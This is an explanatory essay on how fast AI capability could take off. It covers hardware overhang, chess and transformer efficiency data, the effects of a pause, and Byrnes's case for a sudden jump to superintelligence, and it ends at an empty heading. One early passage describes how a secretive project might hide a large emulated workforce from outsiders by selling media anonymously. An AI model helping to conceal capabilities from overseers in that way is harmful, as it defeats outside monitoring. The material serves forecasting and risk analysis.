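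Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, argued in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the project might have better uses for its emulations than selling them. Once an emulation costs less than a skilled worker, the cheapest way to improve emulations is to run copies of the project's own engineers. In Shulman's notation, $s$ is the number of researcher-years already spent on the design, $h$ is the amount of hardware, and $e$ is how many emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Then

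$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \times e(s)$$

Suppose 1,000 engineers spent ten years reaching this point, for a total of 10,000 years of work. A million emulations running at human speed would do the same amount of work in under four days, if they could divide it up and didn't have to wait for experiments.

If $e$ grows in proportion to $s$, research grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it grow ten times as fast. If $e$ grows more slowly than $s$, the percentage growth rate falls over time, whatever the amount of hardware. The equation therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Shulman's, which was that enough hardware would cause an explosion of progress. Nobody has measured how $e$ would change.

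Hanson replied that being good at making emulations wouldn't necessarily make a firm good at making them cheaper. The firm would also lose the rent it could have charged for every copy it kept for its own research. Shulman answered that selling the technology would mean losing control of it, and that keeping the monopoly while improving the product could be worth far more. Language-model developers have since sold access to their models and also used them in their own research.

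Shulman also thought a secretive project could earn money by selling music, games and books online without revealing who had made them. Outsiders would then see no emulation sales, but they might still notice the computers. At 20,000 H100s each, even 1,000 emulations would use half the world's projected stock for the end of 2026, so a project could hide a large workforce only once emulations needed far less computing power.

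## What happens when a late breakthrough meets abundant computing power?

A late breakthrough could bring a very fast takeoff if the new method needs only a chip or two for each copy, because its developer could run an enormous workforce of copies within days of getting the method to work. If each copy needs thousands of chips, even today's data centres could run only a small number. Nobody has measured a hardware overhang for general AI. The closest measurements come from chess, where better software was worth about ten years of progress in hardware.

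### Copies, speed and size

A developer with spare computing power can run more copies of a system, run each copy faster, or train a larger version. Suppose a laboratory owns 200,000 modern chips and discovers how to build a system that matches a skilled professional. The table shows what those chips could do immediately, depending on how many each copy needs.

| | 1 chip per copy | 10,000 chips per copy |
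|---|---|---|
| Copies at human speed | 200,000 | 20 |
| Full-time workers needed to match their hours | 840,000 | 84 |
| Same chips used for speed instead | 2,000 copies at 100 times human speed | 1 copy at 20 times human speed |
| Wait for 200,000 copies if the stock of chips grows fourfold a year | none | 6.6 years |

The hours are based on copies working all week and people working 40 hours. The speeds are based on a copy running a hundred times faster on a hundred times as many chips, which is optimistic because chips lose time passing data to one another.

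Extra speed can help more than extra copies. If a research project takes ten years because each step depends on the one before, 200,000 copies at human speed might still need most of the ten years. Two thousand copies at a hundred times human speed could do the thinking in about five weeks, though they would still have to wait for experiments.

A larger training run might matter more than either. If the laboratory made its discovery with 1,000 chips, using all 200,000 for the same length of time would multiply training compute by 200. At the fivefold annual growth assumed earlier, that increase would take 3.3 years. On Greenblatt's estimates, it would add about 2.3 standard deviations of ability if the method improved with compute as language models do, or 4.6 to 9.2 if it improved as Go programs did. In Go, the whole gap from skilled to strongly superhuman play was 5.5 standard deviations.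 A method that needs 10,000 chips per copy would leave less room to scale up training, since training the first version would probably have used much of the cluster already.

Even for language models, estimates of the number of copies vary widely. Some earlier works divide the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's, 10¹⁵ operations a second. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) calculate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that this method would give OpenAI around 100,000 workers. Their own method gives about 500 times as many, but only for the narrow range of tasks that the models can do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power.

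### Why an early breakthrough might be gentler

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argues that AI tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' computers. If so, human-level AI should arrive soon after cheap computers match the brain. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what would happen if the software took much longer.

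Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives reasons to expect such a delay. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable improvement in machine intelligence. Hiring more people also can't speed up some research, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last.

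If hardware is the last requirement, the first human-level AI will run on roughly the biggest machine its developers can afford. They will have little money for more copies, so takeoff will start at about the pace of hardware improvement. If software is the last requirement, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing idea. Suppose one copy would cost a laboratory's whole budget today, and the price of computing halves every 2.5 years. A laboratory that found the idea 25 years from now could run 1,024 copies on the same budget.

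A late breakthrough would also be harder to prepare for. After decades of disappointing progress, few institutions would want to pay for precautions against something that seemed unlikely. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

That conclusion depends on the missing software arriving more or less at once. If it arrived as a series of improvements, each letting existing computers do a little more useful work, takeoff could come late and still be gradual. Hardware would be plentiful throughout, but no single advance would suddenly make it valuable.

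The early case may not be so gentle either, because training a neural network takes far more computing power than running it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that OpenAI used about 10,000 GPUs to train GPT-4 but could run it on about 8. On those figures, the training cluster could run 1,250 copies as soon as training finished. The reader adds that tripling a model's size multiplies the computing power needed to train it by nine but the power needed to run it by only three, so the gap widens as models grow. A developer at the limit of its hardware could therefore still get a large workforce all at once. Shulman and Sandberg's early case fits brain emulation better, because a scanned brain doesn't need a huge training run first.

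### Running Stockfish on old computers

Researchers can measure a past overhang by running a later program at the speed of earlier computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) did this with Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. Hippke ran it in 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of the same program and a series of older ones, then worked out which year's computers could have searched the same number of positions.

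The modern chess program Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 when run on a 486 desktop processor from 1994, three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue beat him. Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

In 2021 Hippke revised the result in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using Stockfish's measured speed on old machines instead of a general rating of processor speed. In the revision, Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997. Programs written for home computers reached that level in about 2006, so Hippke put the overhang at about ten years at most. Hippke said the first version had implied more like 15.

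The revised date may be a little too late. Hippke lists a 1995 Pentium that ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second. In 22.5 seconds, the thinking time per move used to calibrate the ratings, it would search about 140,000 positions, enough for a rating of around 2980. Hippke warns that speeds matched to years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few, so ten years is a rough figure.

An overhang measured this way also exaggerates the jump that anyone could have made at the time. A team in 1997 could have run the finished Stockfish program on a home computer, but would have had much more trouble developing it, because Stockfish's developers test changes by having versions of the program play thousands of fast games.

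Extra hardware helped Stockfish much less as the program got stronger. It lost 335 Elo points when the number of positions searched per move was halved from 8,500, but only 14 points when the number was halved from 17 million. A developer with a strong chess program and a huge cluster would therefore gain little from letting the program search longer. Running many copies would avoid this limit, but only for work that could be divided among them.

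Hardware can also be abundant but unsuitable. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a chess rating of 3000 on a 1990s Pentium, and some old machines might not have enough memory to run it. If a new AI method needed unusual chips or much more memory, most existing hardware would be useless for it, and developers would have to wait for manufacturers to produce suitable machines.

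### Were new programs just made for bigger machines?

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out that a new chess program can beat an old one because it makes better use of any computer, or because its programmers designed it for computers that the old program's developers never had.

Christiano proposed two matches to tell these apart. In the first, the old program runs on the computer it was written for, and researchers measure how little computing power the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on a modern computer, and researchers measure how much computing power the old program needs to keep up. Suppose the new program needs only 1% of the old computer's power, but the old program needs 10,000 times the modern computer's power. Software has then improved a hundredfold on the old computer, and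 the remaining factor of a hundred comes from adapting to bigger machines.

This matters for takeoff because AI researchers could improve software much faster than anyone could build chip factories. If most past progress in software came from adapting to bigger computers, research on a fixed stock of hardware would bring smaller gains than the record suggests. But after a late breakthrough, the bigger computers would already exist. Developers could make the adaptations that took chess programmers decades, though not immediately, because a program designed for 1,000 chips may not use 200,000 well.

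Hippke tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, pitting Rebel 6.0, a 1990s program, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was worse but not by how much. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Computers at a similar price became eight times faster in those years, but the older program needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one.

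The eightfold increase in computing power raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo points. That is half of the 379 points separating the two versions on a list that rates many programs, or 30% of the 631 points separating them when Stockfish plays only itself. Hippke concluded that computing power explained 30–50% of the progress and software the rest.

These shares probably overstate hardware's contribution. Both gaps were measured on equal hardware, so they leave out the strength the new program gains from a faster computer. If that gain was also about 189 points, the total gain was 568 or 820 points, and hardware's share was between a quarter and a third. The games were also very short, at 30 seconds or less, and the software gain includes Stockfish's switch to a neural network.

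Christiano's question remains open for chess, since nobody has run both matches with the same pair of programs. Tests of SAT solvers by Fichte and colleagues suggest that adaptation matters, because the new solvers beat the old ones by a much wider margin on the modern computer than on the old computer.

One reader objected that chess is a biased choice because its long record of steady progress comes from many small tricks, whereas in some fields a single paper has cut the computing power needed by 20 orders of magnitude. Another gave Go as a counterexample. The program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core without searching ahead, which older programs couldn't match even on large clusters. Computers from twenty years ago could have run KataGo's network but couldn't realistically have trained it, so there was a large overhang for running copies and none for training.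 For methods that learn, the hardware needed for training may limit how early a breakthrough can happen, whatever ideas people have.

### Can copying create a jump?

Once somebody has developed one advanced AI, making more copies takes little effort. AI Impacts argues that this copying can amplify a jump in the world's total intelligence but can't create one. Most products, especially software, take much less work to reproduce than to design. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of people can install it, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

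AI Impacts concedes that human-level software discovered now would probably spread quickly to existing hardware and cause a discontinuity. But that software would already be a huge advance on what came before.

The arithmetic supports this reply as long as the software works alone. If an old program does 80% as much work per chip as a new one, switching 200,000 chips to the new program raises output from the equivalent of 160,000 workers to 200,000. The gain is 25%, the same as on a single chip.

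The reply works less well if the old software needs human help. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and its AI does 95% of the work on each project while people do the other 5%. However many chips the company buys, it can complete only as much research as 20,000 people could, because its staff become the bottleneck. If the next version does all the work, 200,000 chips can replace 200,000 researchers, so a small improvement in the software raises output tenfold.

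With intermediate versions, the same rise would happen in steps. At 98% the company could do the work of 50,000 people, and at 99% the work of 100,000. Copying can therefore create a jump in output only if developers skip most of the last few percentage points. Skipping them may be more likely with a new method than with an improved version of an old one.

Even where AI Impacts is right about proportions, the number of copies determines how much outsiders notice. A hundredfold improvement that leaves a company with 20 digital workers would hardly affect the economy. If it left the company with 200,000, or 50 million, it could change whole industries before anyone had time to respond.

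### Inherited data centres

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Two years later it had about 1.7 million, which drew 1.9 gigawatts of power. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

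Much of this hardware might not exist if another method had led. Cyc grew mainly by employing people to write assertions, and the computing power used for chess rose by only 38% a year. Individual chips might still have become almost as good, because people also bought graphics processors for video games. But it's hard to see who would have bought millions of them for symbolic AI. A laboratory that made a breakthrough in that world might have had to spend years acquiring a cluster, and its chip orders would have given outsiders some warning.

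If a new method replaced language models now, it could run in the data centres built for them. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run 1.7 million copies of the one-chip method in the example, or 170 copies of the method that needs 10,000 chips. Language models developed alongside the hardware they needed, much as in Shulman and Sandberg's early case. A successor would be in the late case, because the success of language models has already paid for a stock of chips it could use.

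A new method would face some limits in using existing chips. OpenAI's chips already serve around a billion users, so moving those chips to a new method would mean giving up revenue or disappointing customers. The chips are also good at the operations neural networks use most, and a very different method might run badly on them.

Existing language models would also make the jump smaller, because they already do useful work on those chips. If the successor did the same work slightly better, it would resemble AI Impacts' audio player. It would have a larger effect on jobs that language models can't finish without people, where it might let the same hardware replace workers instead of assisting them.

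### Would a pause build up an overhang?

Some critics argue that pausing AI development would create an overhang by policy. *AI pause will likely backfire* points out that most proposals restrict AI training but not hardware research. If the computing power that a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty. Developers could use all the gain as soon as the pause ended. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* also argues that a longer pause would make the eventual jump bigger.

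At fivefold growth a year in training compute, developers would normally achieve the hardware part of this jump, a sixteenfold increase, in 1.7 years. If cheaper chips were the only change, a ten-year pause would therefore delay progress by a decade and then return less than two years of it at once. The jump could be larger if companies had kept building data centres or saving money throughout the pause. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was too short to matter, since a stock of chips that quadruples every year grows by about 5% in two weeks.

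AI Impacts argues that an overhang would speed up later progress only if the restrictions ended suddenly or developers evaded them, and only if developers could then catch up to where they would have been otherwise. Catching up is difficult because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a company that had completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment and staff, all of which a pause would reduce.

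*Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that companies would buy fewer chips during a pause, so hardware would improve more slowly. It also argues that the harm from an overhang depends on how quickly developers could use it up. If takeoff would have lasted a couple of years without a pause, and the rebound took just as long, safety researchers would lose no time with advanced systems. The rebound would do much harm only if it took just months.

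There are few historical precedents for a rebound. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for growth that an outside event had interrupted and that then caught up. The closest case was the land speed record, which hardly improved from 1939 to 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the Second World War, and once private buyers could get them, jet-powered cars pushed the record up rapidly for two years, though not quite to its old trend.

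This is weak evidence about AI, partly because few people spent much on breaking land speed records. A reader also objected that AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause, while progress in many other technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself.

The search also deliberately excluded cases where progress stalls for technical reasons and a new method revives it. Optical cables come closer to this, because their performance stalled until engineers combined three changes, then quickly rose back to the old trend.

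Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, prefers a moratorium to a pause because a moratorium would last until society decided to lift it, rather than expiring. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he accepts that computing power could build up during a moratorium, leaving many developers just below the limit and ready to race when the moratorium ended. But a long moratorium could discourage speculative investment. If computing power still built up, he suggests, governments could extend the restrictions to the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment.

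## Does progress stay smooth when one AI method replaces another?

Progress has mostly stayed smooth so far when one AI method has replaced another. No change of method within AI has brought ten years of progress at once on a broad measure of ability. Such changes have brought smaller jumps, though, and faster growth has often followed them. The evidence comes from a handful of cases, and the new methods in recent cases are too similar to each other for us to infer much from them about a very different successor.

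### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years earlier an improvement arrived than it would have on the old trend. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100.

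AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time when it measures a discontinuity. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth in one step, it has only returned to its trend, so the step isn't counted. A breakthrough after decades of stagnation could therefore shock everyone without counting as a discontinuity.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had a jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. The sample contains more jumps than a random one would, because the researchers were looking for them. They collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by offering a bounty, and studied the ones with usable data.

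Many of those jumps appeared in sparse or noisy data, where almost any new point would have looked surprising. Only ten events were clearly more than a century ahead of an established trend. They include the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such an event in any given year. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

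The size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what people measure. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its job. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, yet they weren't clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. So a benchmark score, which is more like a single feature, might jump while the value of AI to employers rises gradually.

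AI Impacts offers a reason for this pattern. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times more to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump. This explanation works only if people know where the threshold is and believe they can reach it.

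### First appearances

AI Impacts leaves out the moment when a measure first rises above zero, because such jumps are not very interesting. For example, when a factory makes the first scooter of a new brand, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which equals infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate.

Even with this exclusion, the arrival of a new kind of AI still counts if an older method already had a score on the same measure. No aeroplane had crossed the Atlantic non-stop before 1919, but ships had been crossing for centuries, so AI Impacts counted the first non-stop flight as a 351-year jump in how fast a military payload could cross. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't affect the record until they could fly far enough, and by then they were several times faster than any ship. The jump would have surprised someone who read only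 the shipping records, but anyone following aviation could have seen it coming.

If a new method overtakes language models now, nearly every test it takes will already have a language model's score for comparison, so the exclusion hardly matters. It would matter more in a history where nobody had built a general AI system before. Even then, AI Impacts would expect an important jump to show up in some broader measure, but it concedes that it may have systematically overlooked very broad measures when unusual technologies arrived.

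### Deep networks in 2012

ImageNet was an annual competition in which programs labelled photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* puts the best error rate in 2010, its first year, at 28.2%. In 2011 every team still got at least 25% wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, while every other team stayed above 25%. The best error rate fell by at most about three percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and by at least 8.6 from 2011 to 2012.

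AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's gain at three years of progress if the error rate falls linearly, four if its logarithm does, and six if its reciprocal rises linearly. All three are below the ten-year mark. But the trend is based on only two earlier competitions, and AI Impacts calls its shape entirely ambiguous, so the finding rules out very little.

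Deep learning spread quickly. Only one or two entries used it in 2012, but almost all did a year later, according to *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a post on the personal blog Entropic Thoughts. By 2015 the best error rate was below 5%, compared with 5.1% for the better of two people who had tried the test. The error rate took about three years to fall from AlexNet's 16.4% to human level, so the faster progress after AlexNet reduced it more than the original jump did.

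LeNet, an earlier network of the same general type, dates from 1998, so for 14 years an observer could have known about the method without a strong reason to expect it to win.

### Transformers in 2017

Before 2017 the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running memory. The most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, which lets each position in a text draw directly on all the earlier ones and can process the positions in parallel during training.

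*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 103 transformers with 127 other models and estimated that switching to a transformer helped about as much as using seven times the training compute. On a logarithmic scale, that was about 20% of the gains from better algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years of progress.

That estimate gives the transformer a single multiplier, whatever the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suspected that the benefit depended on scale. Ho's team had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer, swapped its components one at a time for older ones, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most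 of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the team could explain a gain of less than 100 times.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$ for LSTMs and $C^{-\beta}$ for transformers, where $C$ is training compute and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. A transformer trained with compute $C$ then matches an LSTM trained with $g$ times as much, where

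$$g \propto C^{\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

The exponent is positive, so the advantage keeps growing. The estimates were:

| Comparison | Compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer |
|---|---|
| Small models, easier loss target | 7.9 times as much |
| Small models, harder loss target | 29 times |
| Compute of 2017, extrapolated | 77 times |
| Compute of 2023, extrapolated | 352 times |

The last row is for an early-style transformer trained by Kaplan's recipe, so it understates how fast the advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate that the efficiency of current transformers relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year as compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. That means each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.2.

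In one reconstruction, algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient by 2023, and the transformer accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Another 16% comes from replacing Kaplan's recipe for balancing model size and training data with Hoffmann's. Most other changes were minor, so progress looks like long stretches of small refinements with an occasional major design change.

Whether the transformer's arrival in 2017 counts as a discontinuity depends on the measure. Other changes made algorithms about 9.5 times more efficient over those 11 years, or 23% a year. At that rate, the transformer's 77-fold gain would have taken about 21 years, well past the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Some of those other changes came after 2017, so this rate is only a stand-in for the earlier one. But developers were also buying more compute, and effective compute, which combines hardware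 and algorithmic gains, was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the same 77-fold gain would have taken less than three years.

Small tests would have given poor warning of how well transformers work at scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) explains that the transformer's overhead outweighs its benefits at low compute, and cites earlier research that found LSTMs more efficient in small models. Gundlach's team goes further and suggests that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers without large budgets would reasonably drop such methods.

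The transformer's benefit depended on scale, which also helps explain why the trend looked smooth. Developers in 2017 didn't yet have enough computing power to get the full benefit. They got it over the following years as budgets grew, so a single design change looked like steady algorithmic progress. If someone had first thought of the transformer in 2023, when LSTMs were already running on that year's computers, the whole gain would have been available at once.

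The numbers above 29 are long extrapolations, and small errors in the slopes would change them a lot. Gundlach's team found little research on how best to scale LSTMs, and years of tuning might have narrowed the gap. Their total would also have to be 6.5 times larger to reach the 22,000 they set out to explain.

### Reasoning models in 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It estimates about nine times as much on a set of hard science questions and roughly ten times as much overall, though anything from one to a hundred times was plausible. Some of this improvement comes from letting the model think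 for longer when it answers, so it isn't purely a gain in training.

Epoch AI's index allows a rough comparison with AI Impacts' method. The best model before o1-mini was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0 in June 2024. Six months later o1 scored 142.7. The best score had been rising by 3 points a year since GPT-4, or by about 8 a year including the less certain data from before 2023. Even if o1-mini and o1 count as a single step, the jump equals only one to four years of progress at the earlier rates.

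The change in pace mattered more. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Extending the slower trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 142 for June 2026. The actual best score was 162.5, which the slower trend would have taken more than three additional years to reach.

Other technologies have behaved the same way. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new family of materials arrived in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. When a new method takes the lead, forecasters should probably worry less about the size of the first jump than about the rate of progress afterwards.

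Reasoning may not have caused the faster growth, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to five months before o1-preview. A contributor to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes a similar objection about METR's time horizons, where several models without built-in reasoning already fit the faster trend. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer around that time.

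The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can easily reward correct ones. Progress didn't speed up on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, though WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

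### Why the record may stay smooth

A new method usually starts out worse than the old one. Suppose the old method gains 6 points a year, and the new one gains 14 but starts 8 points behind. The new method catches up after one year. From then on, the best available score rises by 14 points a year instead of 6, but it never jumps. The score stays smooth only if people run the new method on the same tests while it is still behind. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because planes couldn't make the trip until they were already much faster than ships.

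Developers also combine new methods with old ones. Reasoning models are language models with further training, AlphaGo added neural networks to an existing search method, and Stockfish kept its search when it adopted a network. Each hybrid kept nearly all of its predecessor's abilities, so only the addition was new. People can also combine old and new tools themselves. AI Impacts points out that self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation, because human drivers already use computers to find the way. But a computer can't give a human driver its reaction time, so some abilities may still arrive all at once.

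Once a method shows promise on a well-known test, many teams work on it, and scores improve in small steps. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that part of this smoothness comes from how researchers choose to work. Batch normalisation, a way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a convenient range, was a large advance, and removing it from later image models would make them much worse. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best ImageNet error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks the gain was small because the researchers stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record.

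If that's right, published records are smoother than the underlying progress. A company racing to build a more capable AI has no reason to stop at a small improvement, so outsiders shouldn't assume its next model will beat the last by only enough to justify a paper.

### Why the next change could be different

The last step to human level would be a big one if only a few breakthroughs remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines "few" as at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs. It defines "intermediate" as three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 smaller breakthroughs, which is about as many as AI has had so far or somewhat more. The post also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four conceptual advances still to come: understanding language or common sense, building up knowledge over time, discovering hierarchy, and deciding what to think about next.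 Language models have since made much progress on the first.

If two equal breakthroughs closed Davidson's whole 10,000-fold capability gap, each would contribute a factor of 100, equivalent to 1.7 years of progress at the fifteenfold annual growth used earlier. If it took forty equal breakthroughs, each would be equivalent to about a month. This comparison assumes that more compute could substitute for a breakthrough. If no amount of compute could, the old trend would never have reached the same capability, and measuring the breakthrough in years of earlier progress would make no sense.

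The project assumes that breakthroughs are roughly equal in size. Gundlach's results contradict this, at least for language models, where one change improved efficiency more than all the others combined. So the last breakthrough could be very large even if dozens remain, although in that case it is more likely to be one of the many small ones.

A bigger problem is that the winning methods of 2012, 2017 and 2024 were all neural networks trained on data. They ran on the same kind of chips, and researchers could reuse much of their software, data and experience. The 2012 change was the most radical of the three, because networks that learned what to look for replaced programs that relied on features people had designed. However, there are only two years of data from before that change. The Go programmers who switched to Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 weren't using neural networks, and their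 programs made 13 or 14 years of ordinary progress within a few years. That is the largest gain of the four relative to the earlier trend in performance, but four cases are too few to show that a switch between less similar methods brings a bigger jump.

Jumps may also be more common early in a technology's life. A reader of Greenblatt's post contrasts the first planes that could fly more than a few kilometres with today's airliners, which improve only modestly from year to year. Language models may already be a mature technology in this sense. A successor built on different principles, such as a learning method much closer to the brain's, would be back at the early stage.

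Such a method might also be missing from the usual records while it was still weak. An emulated mouse would never get a score on Epoch's index, so brain emulation would first appear there once a human brain had been emulated.

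## Could a new method go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years?

A new method could go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years if it did nothing impressive until it was almost finished. Steven Byrnes, who expects a future kind of AI that learns much like the brain does, thinks this is the most likely outcome. Ryan Greenblatt expects weaker versions to appear first, running on large clusters of chips and perhaps combined with language models. Both views are conjecture because nobody has the method yet, but they differ on some points that outsiders could check.

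### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes made his case in a 2025 post, *Foom & Doom 1*. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He argues that:

1. The human brain uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that is far more efficient than anything in today's AI.
2. Language models lack this algorithm, and more training won't give it to them.
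3. Somebody will find it eventually, probably in 5 to 25 years.
4. Once the new method does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will be enough to reach superintelligence.
5. Training will need so little computing power that each attempt takes only weeks.
6. The whole passage from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence will therefore take two years at most, and possibly no time at all.

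Thirty person-years is two years' work for a team of 15. In the AI 2027 scenario, where language models lead, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research. At Byrnes's lower extreme, a single training run would take the method from looking irrelevant to superintelligence, perhaps within a week.

Byrnes's scenario doesn't require AI to improve itself. He expects that once somebody finds the right algorithm, making it more intelligent will be easy (low "recalcitrance" in Bostrom's formula), so ordinary research effort would be enough. In early 2026 he told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that developers with a human-level system could run it a hundred times faster and make a million cooperating copies, which would already amount to superintelligence.

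### Is there a simple algorithm to find?

Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. Its learning algorithm has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans split from chimpanzees. The cortex, which he considers the source of human intelligence, consists of about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each. Humans later invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain that had evolved on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works, and the simulations built on those theories do nothing useful.

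Greenblatt, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, doubts that a simple core would make the remaining work quick. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to develop it. He also thinks the brain is much more complicated than a language model. Another commenter cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, there may be no hidden algorithm left to find. The same commenter points out that several alternatives to the transformer match it but don't substantially beat it, which suggests they all face the same bottleneck.

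Such a valuable algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in potentially very profitable technology are rare, as the historical record also suggests, but cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as inventions that could have come years earlier. Cost may be another reason. One commenter puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which costs about $200,000 today and might cost $30,000 in five years. Researchers can only now afford many experiments on that scale.

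The claim about language models is easier to test. Byrnes told Liron to imagine millions of them sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data. People in a similar position invented language, mathematics and the modern economy. He thinks language models couldn't do the same, because most of their knowledge is in their weights, and new ideas that exist only in the text they are reading can't support decades of further ideas. He no longer says language models will plateau, since even chess programs keep getting better at chess.

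Byrnes also said that language models were much better at imitating what people do over minutes or perhaps hours than over days or weeks. Soon afterwards, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That doesn't refute him, because his standard is an AI that can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. But his position gets harder to defend each time the horizon grows, and if language models reach superintelligence by themselves, his scenario won't happen.

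### How much computing power would the first version need?

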